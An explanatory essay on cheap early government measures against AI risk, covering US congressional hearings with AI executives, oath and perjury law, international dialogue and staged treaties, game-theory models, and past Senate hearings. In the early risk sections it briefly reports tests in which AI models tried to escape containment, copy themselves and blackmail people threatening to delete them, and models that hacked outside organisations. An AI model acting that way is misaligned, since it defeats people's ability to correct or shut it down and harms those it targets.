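# Low-cost early government measures on AI risk: public hearings for AI executives and first steps in international co-operation

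## What the two measures are

Before it has comprehensive rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a government can hold public hearings for AI executives and take first steps in international co-operation. At the hearings, a legislative committee questions the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems, in public and on the record. The steps in co-operation range from informal talks between scientists of rival countries to a treaty that sets up meetings and reporting but no limits. Supporters call both measures costless.

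### The companies and the risks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and China also has its own. Developers train these models rather than write them line by line. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the most powerful systems, told senators that developers use vast amounts of data and computing power to produce billions of numbers. He said that understanding what goes on inside those numbers is an unsolved scientific problem.

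The plainest risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Tests have already shown small precursors of this. Leahy mentioned tests in which models tried to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers or blackmail people who threatened to delete them. In August 2026, a group of House Democrats asking for sworn testimony cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models under test had hacked outside organisations (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

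Human extinction is the extreme case. Several companies aim to build superintelligence, a system much smarter than people at everything. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, argued to a Canadian House of Commons committee early in 2026 that developers can instil goals in a model only approximately. A small error might then lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own ends. Krueger had initiated the 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the same session, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, said that many of the people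 building these systems put the odds at 10 to 20 per cent. These are judgements rather than measurements, and not everyone is persuaded. After Leahy made a similar case in the Senate, Senator Paula Simons replied that she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and put her questions to the other witness.

Competition makes the risks harder to manage. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They turned to a government because a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors (Axios, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026), some of which are abroad.

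### How a hearing works

To learn what a frontier developer is doing, legislators depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish. Krueger complained in testimony on openparliament.ca that perhaps five years ago companies published most of their research, but now they release very little. A hearing lets legislators ask for information that companies have not published. The United States is the natural place to start, because most Western frontier developers have their headquarters there and Congress has strong powers to question people. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes those powers in detail.

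Congressional committees hold the hearings, and in practice the chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether one takes place. The subject must fall within the committee's jurisdiction, and the hearing must serve a legislative purpose. Courts interpret legislative purpose broadly to cover any topic on which Congress could pass a law, so the safety practices of AI companies easily qualify. However, a committee may not put a company on trial or expose someone's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure.

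The committee chair normally invites witnesses first, and many accept. If an executive declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House chairs can issue one on their own. In the Senate, nearly every chair first needs the consent of the ranking member, who leads the other party on the committee.

The chair opens the hearing with a statement that defines its subject. This definition matters legally because Congress can punish a refusal to answer only if the question was pertinent to the inquiry. Many committees let the chair decide whether to put witnesses under oath; others require it. Witnesses have no right to make an opening statement but can usually read a short one, and committees may ask for a written version in advance. Members then take turns asking questions, often alternating between the parties. House rules guarantee each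 committee member up to five minutes with each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024).

Five minutes is not long for a technical subject. Canadian committees also limit speaking time. When a member asked near the end of Krueger's session what the committee could do to begin negotiations on an international AI agreement, the chair asked the witnesses to make their answers "as quick as 10 seconds". Members of Congress can partly make up for the short time by sending written questions afterwards. The replies are published with the transcript, which may not appear for months.

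An executive who testifies may refuse under the Fifth Amendment to give an answer that could help convict them of a crime, but a corporation has no such right. A lawyer may sit beside the witness and advise on constitutional rights but may not answer for the witness, and neither has a right to cross-examine anyone.

A person who wilfully ignores a subpoena risks contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The House or the Senate refers the case to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors claim the discretion to drop it. Even a conviction may not get Congress the answer it wanted. A civil suit works better for that, because a judge can order the witness to comply and punish continued defiance as contempt of court. In the 2023–24 Congress, the Senate approved such a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company.

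### Oaths and falsehoods

Calls for hearings with AI executives usually ask for testimony under oath, so that prosecutors can treat a knowing falsehood as perjury. But Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code also punishes knowing falsehoods told without an oath, if they are made in an investigation or review that a congressional committee has authorised. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. In 1995, the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that an earlier version of the section did not cover false statements to courts, and its reasoning excluded false statements to Congress as well. Congress restored the coverage in 1996, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*.

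So the oath adds less in law than its prominence suggests. It can even create a technical weakness, because perjury requires a quorum, normally two members in the House, when the false statement is made. Co-Equal's practical guide to House hearings warns that members often let a hearing continue with only one of them present, which may undermine a later perjury case. The oath does add solemnity, and may make the witness more careful.

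Neither rule covers evasive answers. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury. Forecasts are also hard to prosecute. If a chief executive wrongly predicts that the company will keep its next model under control, a prosecutor would have to show that the executive did not believe the prediction. The criminal law is easier to apply to statements about past and present facts, such as what a test found, when the company learned of an incident, and whom it told.

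### Why the minority cannot call one

Ranking members and ordinary members of Congress cannot start an official hearing or issue a subpoena. Once the majority has called a hearing, the minority has a limited right to call its own witnesses but almost no other formal power over who appears. For inquiries into the executive branch, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* states that officials may choose whether to answer requests from ranking and ordinary members.

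This is why Casar and his colleagues addressed their letter to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, called it a routing problem, since Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled scheduling. A hearing costs little money, but one of them has to be willing to hold it.

### Committees in Britain and Canada

British and Canadian committees can also summon witnesses and take evidence on oath. But a summons from Westminster or Ottawa has no legal force in California, so an American chief executive who stays there can decline to attend, as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook did when a Canadian committee summoned him in 2019. Even domestically, the sanctions are weak. The British House of Commons last fined somebody in 1666 and has imprisoned nobody since the nineteenth century.

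The one large exception for Britain is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, within reach of a British summons. The American power is limited too, since the House rule on subpoenas covers persons and entities "within the United States". No Western legislature can compel the head of a Chinese developer who is in China to testify in person, so a government concerned about what happens there needs some kind of contact with another government.

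### Interviews, meetings and letters

A public hearing is the most visible way to question a company, but committees can also use depositions. In a deposition, committee lawyers question a witness under oath and in private, often with no member of Congress present, and keep a transcript. The Congressional Research Service suggests that witnesses may answer more candidly in private, and depositions also let staff find out before a hearing which witnesses have useful information. Depositions are probably better than hearings for establishing facts. Each can also produce leads for the other. During the Watergate investigation, John Dean, a White House adviser, raised the possibility of a taping system in his Senate testimony. Committee staff followed it up, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed that the tapes existed.

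Other formats are less formal. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable for lawmakers, AI executives and academics. The only public record of a private meeting is what the participants choose to disclose. Johnson met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in June 2026, and little is publicly known about the meeting except that Johnson afterwards called it very good and productive.

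Letters can contain sharper questions than any of these, because their writers have time to draft them. Stanciuc reported that Casar's office sent the companies 23 numbered questions with a deadline of 24 August. But companies don't have to answer a letter from individual members. Section 1001 also seems not to cover a false reply, because it applies only to an inquiry under the authority of a committee or another congressional office. The same is true of a private conversation with a party leader.

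### First steps between governments

International measures differ in how much they commit a state to. In unofficial dialogue, scientists or former officials from rival countries meet and compare what they consider dangerous. These talks commit neither government to anything, and either can disown the result. They can continue when relations are bad, but the participants can't make promises for their governments. In official dialogue, serving officials meet under instructions from their governments. A state still commits itself to little more than attending, but what its officials say counts as its position.

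An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. To set one up, the two governments have to agree on who answers, what counts as serious and how much a warning should disclose. If a model escaped from a company's test and attacked computers in another country, that country might well suspect a deliberate attack by a state, and a prompt warning could correct the mistake before anybody retaliated. An incident channel is therefore a confidence-building measure, a modest arrangement to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. It matters most between the United States and China.

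In a shared scientific assessment, experts from many countries write a common report on what AI systems can do and how they might fail. The report does not prescribe policy, but negotiators who accept its findings have less to disagree about. In joint testing, government specialists from different countries examine the same model, or use the same tests, and compare results. This is more demanding, because the specialists need access to the model and may have to reveal methods that have military or commercial value.

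A framework agreement is a treaty that sets up meetings and reporting first and leaves binding limits for later. It is the most demanding step on this scale because states usually have to ratify it. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

States need not take these steps in this order. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues for separating consensus from formal agreement, and agreement from implementation, when no crisis is pressing, because states can then signal commitment without finding the resources at once. Its argument is not specific to AI, but Leahy takes a similar view of AI. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he counted acknowledging the risks, and raising them at home and abroad, among the "first steps" towards outlawing dangerous development. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk,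 also included intermediate steps to lay the groundwork for co-ordination.

### What "costless" means

Supporters call a measure "low-cost" when it needs no new law and little money, places no limit on what developers may build, and is easy to reverse. A government can leave a dialogue after one meeting, and although it cannot undo a hearing, it need not hold another. The term is not literally accurate, since the Congressional Research Service states that "Oversight has costs", chiefly the time of members of Congress and staff, which is scarce.

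*Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing to regulate AI, uses a related standard when it promises "only negligible burdens on AI companies". But its programme is wider and includes strong regulatory institutions with flexible powers, which require money and probably legislation.

Other proposals made to Canada's parliament are not low-cost, because they would restrict companies and be hard to undo once factories had closed or investors had gone elsewhere. Leahy pointed the senators to nuclear power, where a company must satisfy a regulator that its reactor design is safe before it gets a licence to build. He also asked Canada to begin negotiating an international ban on superintelligence. Opening negotiations counts as a low-cost measure here, but the ban itself would not. In openparliament.ca's record of the Commons session, Aguirre proposed chips with built-in controls that would let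 somebody verify their use or shut them off, while Krueger wanted to stop making advanced AI chips.

Lawmakers can pursue more than one kind of measure at once. In September 2026 Casar called on Congress both to convene hearings and to pass the superintelligence ban he had drafted with Senator Bernie Sanders, Common Dreams reported. The state legislators who signed the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had already gone further than hearings by writing binding state laws.

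The case for these measures rests on the claims that they cost almost nothing and that they reduce risk. The cost must include staff time, disclosed secrets and any stronger action that legislators put off because they had already done something. A hearing reduces risk if a developer changes its conduct, or if legislators and voters learn something that leads them to act. An incident channel reduces risk if a warning arrives and somebody believes it. A measure could easily cost little without reducing risk, since the features that keep its cost low, above all that it binds nobody, may also make it weak.

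## Theory: when a cheap early step helps and when it does not

A government that regulates a technology early has to guess at its harms, but if it waits until they are plain, too many people may depend on the technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the harms are hard to guess early because young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only after people have built them into products and used them widely. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes fast, it spreads across many industries, and outsiders cannot see how it works.

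Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Another possibility is to make later control easier, and the theoretical case for low-cost measures depends largely on whether taking them now can do that.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality*, which Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026, applies this idea to AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the institutions, legal powers and knowledge to regulate well later. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary. They also assume that building the capacity for this oversight takes years, so governments can't simply wait.

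One objection to early rules is that legislators guess badly and then struggle to change the rules. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. If the bill had become law, California would have had to pass another to correct the threshold.

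Winter and Bullock worry about burdens on innovation but hardly at all about public money, and would have governments spend an "almost unlimited amount" of it. Some of their measures would need very little public money and place very little burden on companies. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. Laws that make companies publish their safety policies mostly require documents that the companies already produced voluntarily. Protection for whistleblowers might lead to a few frivolous lawsuits. Sharing information about models with allied governments places no significant burden on the companies.

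Other items on the list are more burdensome. Independent audits take more of a company's time and expose its secrets to more people. Government testing of models requires expensive specialists, whom companies can offer many times a public salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock still consider that far too little. Even most of the less burdensome items need a new law, so only information sharing between governments clearly counts as "low-cost" in the strict sense. Hearings with AI executives are not on the list, although they fit its logic because they let governments gather information before deciding.

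The strategy works only if a warning comes early enough to act on. Someone who expects a sudden, irreversible loss of control will think that it may be too late to regulate by the time anyone tries. Winter and Bullock reply that limits in democracies might not lower the risk, since research would continue in authoritarian states, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Neither reply is about how much warning there will be. If there is little, preparation is better than nothing but a poor substitute for restriction.

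### Patrols and alarms

Legislators also have to want the information. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a classic article on how Congress supervises government agencies, distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". With police patrols, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to detect problems, and responds when they complain. In *The Bureaucracy*, Magazinnik explains to MIT students that the theory predicts that members who want re-election will prefer fire alarms, because other people do the monitoring and members get credit for fixing things their voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz thought this kept agencies accountable with almost no effort from Congress, and did not regard it as neglect.

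Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) is more critical of the arrangement. Routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes, while responding to an alarm gets headlines. If this is right, AI hearings will cluster after incidents and then stop. That may be enough to draw attention to a danger, but it is a poor way to find out whether a company kept a promise it made a year earlier.

AI lacks a full set of what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire alarms. Whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports would both serve as alarms, but both need legislation. Casar's letter relied on incidents that the companies had announced themselves, and there would have been no alarm if a company had kept quiet.

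The theory also concerns agencies, which Congress creates and can reshape, rather than private companies such as frontier developers. *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight of agencies "gets its bite from an implicit threat of legislative sanctions". If so, a hearing should have even less force with a company that doubts Congress will legislate. That doubt is reasonable, since only 27 bills became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. A hearing may build support for a law, and the prospect of a law gives the company a reason to take the hearing seriously, so the two are partly complements.

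### What a hearing is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hearing costs 1 unit, including staff time, and has a 5 per cent chance of improving a later decision by 100 units. Its expected benefit is 5 units, so its net value is 4. This is its option value, because legislators keep the choice open and may be better informed when they make it.

Now suppose the hearing also has a 10 per cent chance of displacing a law worth 60, because members feel they have dealt with the subject or because the session uses up the time for a bill. The expected loss is 6, and the total becomes 5 − 1 − 6 = −2. If the chance of displacement is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 3 and the total is +1. The hearing breaks even when the chance is 4/60, or just under 7 per cent. A measure that seems to have no downside can thus do net harm through a side effect that would be very hard to detect.

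Winter and Bullock make a similar calculation but leave out displacement. They argue that even if the money spent on a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some benefit justifies it, given how much is at stake. This justifies the direct cost but doesn't settle the problem of displacement, because higher stakes increase both the possible benefit and the possible loss from displacement. If the 100 and the 60 are multiplied by a thousand, the example with a 10 per cent chance of displacement becomes 5,000 − 1 − 6,000, which is still negative even though the hearing's own cost is now negligible.

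They also advise people who want stricter rules to support these measures while continuing to campaign for the stricter ones. The advice is sound if the two don't compete. A hearing can displace a law only if the law had some chance of passing. A hearing can also make a law more likely. If it raised the chance of the law by 5 percentage points instead of lowering it, the total would be 5 − 1 + 3 = 7. Finding out how often each of these happens requires evidence.

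The 5 per cent chance of a better decision also needs scrutiny. A hearing cannot improve a decision if members would vote the same way whatever they heard, or if the witness would give the same answer whether or not it was true.

### When an answer carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds no one. Such a message can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would hate it, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If everyone wants the demanding job because it pays better, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing.

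A company's interests probably match a committee's only in part. A simple version of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of such cases shows how much the committee can hope to learn. In this version, the danger of a new AI model is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the executive knows the true value. The company wants the committee's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth, but no lower, because a disaster would hurt the company too.

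An exact answer is not credible. If the committee believed it, the executive would understate the danger by 0.1, and if the committee added 0.1 back, the executive would subtract more. A vague answer can still be credible. Suppose the executive says only "low" or "high", and the committee takes "low" to mean anything up to 0.7. It then estimates the danger at the midpoint of each range, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". An executive who knows the danger is 0.8 wants the committee to believe 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, and so honestly says "high". When the danger is 0.6, the executive wants the committee to believe 0.5 and honestly says "low". The cutoff is 0.7 because an executive who knows the danger is exactly 0.7 does equally well with either answer.

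So the committee learns something, but "low" covers more than two-thirds of the scale. As the company's interests move further from the public's, the cutoff between "low" and "high" rises. Once the company wants an estimate 0.25 below the truth, the executive says "low" whatever the danger is. The committee's own distrust can also make testimony uninformative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that these games always have a "babbling" outcome, in which messages carry no information. If members assume that every executive is lying, an executive gains nothing by being informative.

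An answer is no longer cheap talk when the speaker can be penalised for a false one. In the simplest model, lying is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, lying is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in five. An oath raises the penalty only modestly, since such lies are already a crime without one. Documents raise the chance of getting caught, because a committee that already holds a company's internal test results can compare them with what its chief executive says.

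Rival witnesses do the same if they know the facts and have something to gain by correcting the record. A former safety researcher may be ideal. The head of a competing company knows the technology but not necessarily what happened inside the other firm, and both companies may want the committee to believe the same thing about regulation. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement between scholars who expect officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators systematically and scholars who trust extensive oversight to deal with the problem. For AI companies, much depends on the committee's preparation. If it has no documents and no other informed witness, an executive can lie at little risk, so sworn testimony remains close to cheap talk.

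### Two games between states

States can't make each other testify under oath. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI development or race ahead with it. The table shows invented payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| This state's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in the trust dilemma, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

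The two games differ only in what a state gets by racing against one that restrains. In the trust dilemma it gets 3, less than the 4 it gets from joint restraint, so each state wants to restrain if the other will. If the other races, it wants to race too, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect of each other. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Talk can help because a state that initially puts *p* at one-half would race, but a believable promise could raise its estimate above two-thirds.

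In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 5. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, so both race and get 2 each, even though each would get 4 if both held back. A promise of restraint doesn't change this, because the state making it has no reason to keep it and the other state would race even if it believed the promise.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the dangers make winning worse than joint restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But governments act on the payoffs they expect. A leader who expects to control superintelligence and gain a decisive military advantage would put the payoff from winning at 5, while one who expects to lose control would put it at 3 or much lower. According to *Strategic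 Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), powerful actors are tempted to see AI as a race and neglect the threats they share.

This gives early steps a second use. A shared scientific assessment, which concerns facts rather than promises, could persuade a government that it is in a trust dilemma after all. But it has to persuade both sides, because a state that values joint restraint will still race if it thinks its rival expects to gain more by racing than by joint restraint.

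### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, argued in 1990 that talk should fail even in the trust dilemma. A state that has secretly decided to race gets 3 if the other state restrains and 2 if the other races, so it will promise restraint to get the other to restrain. A state that really means to restrain makes the same promise, so the other state cannot tell from the promise which kind it is dealing with.

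Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of the objection but still suspect that talk would help a good deal. A state that expects the other to believe its promise does best by keeping it, because joint restraint yields 4 and cheating yields only 3. They call such a promise self-committing. In an earlier paper, Farrell wrote that the objection is compelling if the speaker has already chosen what to do, but much less clear if the speaker talks first and decides afterwards.

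Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran an experiment on this dispute with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played for small sums with changing, anonymous partners. In the main version, one player in each pair sent a written message saying which move they intended to make, and then both chose. The pairs reached the better outcome 86 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent when nobody could send a message. When the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, the figure was 38 per cent, much as Farrell had suggested. In that version, some groups co-operated almost throughout, while co-operation quickly collapsed in others.

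In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of written message, senders promised to co-operate 71 times out of 90 but kept the promise 7 times. Both players co-operated in 2 per cent of the pairings. As the theory predicts, whether players kept their promises depended on the payoffs and not just on their honesty.

Other results are less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that talk helped but agreements were fragile in games of Aumann's type. Charness reports that their players announced the co-operative move 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they could not talk. Both players sent messages in that experiment, whereas only one did in Charness's. When he reran the game with the same payoffs and one-way messages, pairs reached the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.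 He could not say for certain why the results differed. The weaker result may be the better guide to diplomacy, because diplomacy is two-way.

Students playing for about ten dollars differ greatly from governments that fear for their survival. The finding about timing probably carries over best, since its logic doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. A promise of restraint from a state that has not yet built its largest data centres could still affect what it does. If the state already has a secret programme, its promise is much closer to the case in which Aumann is right.

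### From talk to a treaty

In a prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint is stable only if something changes the payoffs, and inspection can do that. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a state that races in secret, early enough for the other state to start racing too, in which case each gets 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than 4, the payoff from joint restraint, once *d* exceeds one-third. Inspectors who miss most violations could therefore still make joint restraint stable. But both states must agree to inspections before they can begin, and the inspectors need methods that work.

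Proposals for staged agreements use modest early steps to prepare for more demanding ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, draft a treaty and outline one path to it. The United States and China would start research on verification and issue a joint declaration by their leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, make annual confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and give advance notice of very large training runs.

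The two states negotiate limits and test ways to check each other's use of AI chips only after that. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is somewhat less than some existing models have needed. The remaining stages are research into how to build superintelligence safely and, eventually, building it. Scher and colleagues present this path as a hypothetical scenario and acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

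*Taking control*, by Andrea Miotti, put the restrictive step first. It proposed that one major country cap the computing power used in training, set up a direct line to the developers and practise shutting systems down. That country would then draft a treaty for most major AI powers to sign within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but they did not sign one in that time. Starting with declarations and hotlines is easier, but a government can continue that way for years without restricting anything.

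The main objection to staged agreements is that the first step may become the last. Miotti classed a summit that only endorsed voluntary measures as "insufficient", because it would let companies govern themselves and allow development to continue until danger was much closer. Aumann's reasoning also supports the objection. A state that plans to race loses nothing by signing a declaration or answering a hotline, so its participation is little evidence of whether it will accept limits later. Disclosures that the other side can check are better evidence, because a state with something to hide has more to lose by making them.

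Delay is another problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* found that good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the challenge early, built trust over years and eventually concluded treaties with rigorous verification. But states may not have years to build trust. Scher and colleagues warn that if states wait too long, advances in AI or the spread of the necessary hardware could make an agreement impossible to verify.

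The objection that a weak first step displaces a stronger one is less convincing when nothing stronger was available. If no government would have signed binding limits this year, a hotline does not take the place of a treaty, and some older framework agreements had limits added later. The objection is more convincing for domestic hearings, because the legislature might have passed a law instead.

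A first step can also include a commitment to the next one. For domestic rules, Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a specified event occurs. States could similarly agree in advance to open talks on limits as soon as any model fails an agreed safety test. They would first have to agree on the test, and a government that intended to race would have a strong incentive to prolong those negotiations.

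## What AI executives told legislators, 2023 to 2025

Between May 2023 and June 2025, committees of the US Congress publicly questioned people from frontier AI developers several times, and senators met company heads privately. This section compares the private meetings and four of the hearings by who came and on what terms, what members asked about catastrophic risk, what the companies disclosed or conceded, and what followed within about a year.

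### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. All three came by invitation and, as is the committee's custom, took an oath. Hendrix (2023) published the exchanges the same day in *Transcript*.

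Altman asked for regulation. Senator John Kennedy wanted specific rules, and Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He would also require models to pass safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and have independent experts audit the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which models would need a licence, Altman suggested those that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

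Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. But the executives differed on what regulation they wanted. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she softened her position somewhat when Senator Cory Booker asked her again later.

The senators did less well on catastrophic risk. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus said he doubted that unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had not said what was. Altman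 then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways. He gave no example, and Blumenthal thanked him and moved on. An informed rival witness had exposed the evasion, but no senator followed it up.

The senators learned little at the session about what was happening inside OpenAI. Altman's most specific answer came when Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, its next major model, and had no plans to do so in the following six months. The first part was a sworn claim about a present fact, which is the kind of statement prosecutors can most easily test, but the senators had no evidence for it beyond his word.

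The public setting drew out one commitment. Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that Altman told him before the session that he supported an international agency for AI. Marcus urged him to tell the Senate but didn't expect him to. Altman did, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent.

### Extinction on the agenda

Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They too testified under oath. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened by discussing AI systems that copy themselves, resist being turned off or cause human extinction. He also welcomed the promises seven companies had just made at the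 White House, but called them only a start because they were unspecific and unenforceable.

Amodei spoke mainly about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such weapons require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that AI tools could already supply part of it, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that AI could supply the rest within two to three years. Anthropic had briefed government officials on this in private. At the hearing, Amodei made a version of the warning public and gave a date by which legislators could check it.

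Amodei also told the senators that private action was not enough and that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Russell wanted a compulsory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report AI incidents, as airlines report accidents, and the witnesses supported the idea. Accepting these duties on the record was a real concession for a company head, although no law imposed them, so Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing.

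Blumenthal said the earlier hearings had led him and Hawley to introduce a bill denying AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. In September the two senators published an outline for a broader law that included licensing, and the subcommittee held another hearing. Neither proposal became law within a year.

Blumenthal's account is the most direct evidence that any of these hearings led to a bill. But he told the May hearing that he had advocated abolishing Section 230 about fifteen years earlier, so the testimony may have given him an occasion to act on a view he already held.

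### The closed forums

The September hearing took place the day before the first AI Insight Forum (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted nine of these closed meetings that autumn, where senators heard from company heads, researchers, trade unionists and campaigners. One of the last dealt with doomsday scenarios, so catastrophic risk received more dedicated time at the forums than at most public hearings.

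After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI. That reveals very little, because an executive who wanted licences and one who wanted a few voluntary standards could both have raised a hand. Participants may have been franker in private, and some of their written statements are public, but there is no transcript showing what anyone conceded.

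The forums led to a 31-page roadmap for legislation, which the four senators who organised them issued in May 2024. In its introduction, on the U.S. Senate website, the senators acknowledge risks to jobs and national security as well as large benefits. They left the drafting to the committees, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in the year after the forums.

### Altman returns

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. No independent scientist sat on the panel. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, had announced that the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025).

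The official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows no oath before the opening statements. Tim Sheehy, the first senator to ask questions, joked that he slept better about the Terminator knowing that these witnesses were in charge. He then asked each of them to say in five words what they needed from government to win the race. Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a lobbying firm's summary of the hearing, lists subjects including export controls, data centres, copyright and deepfakes, but not catastrophic risk.

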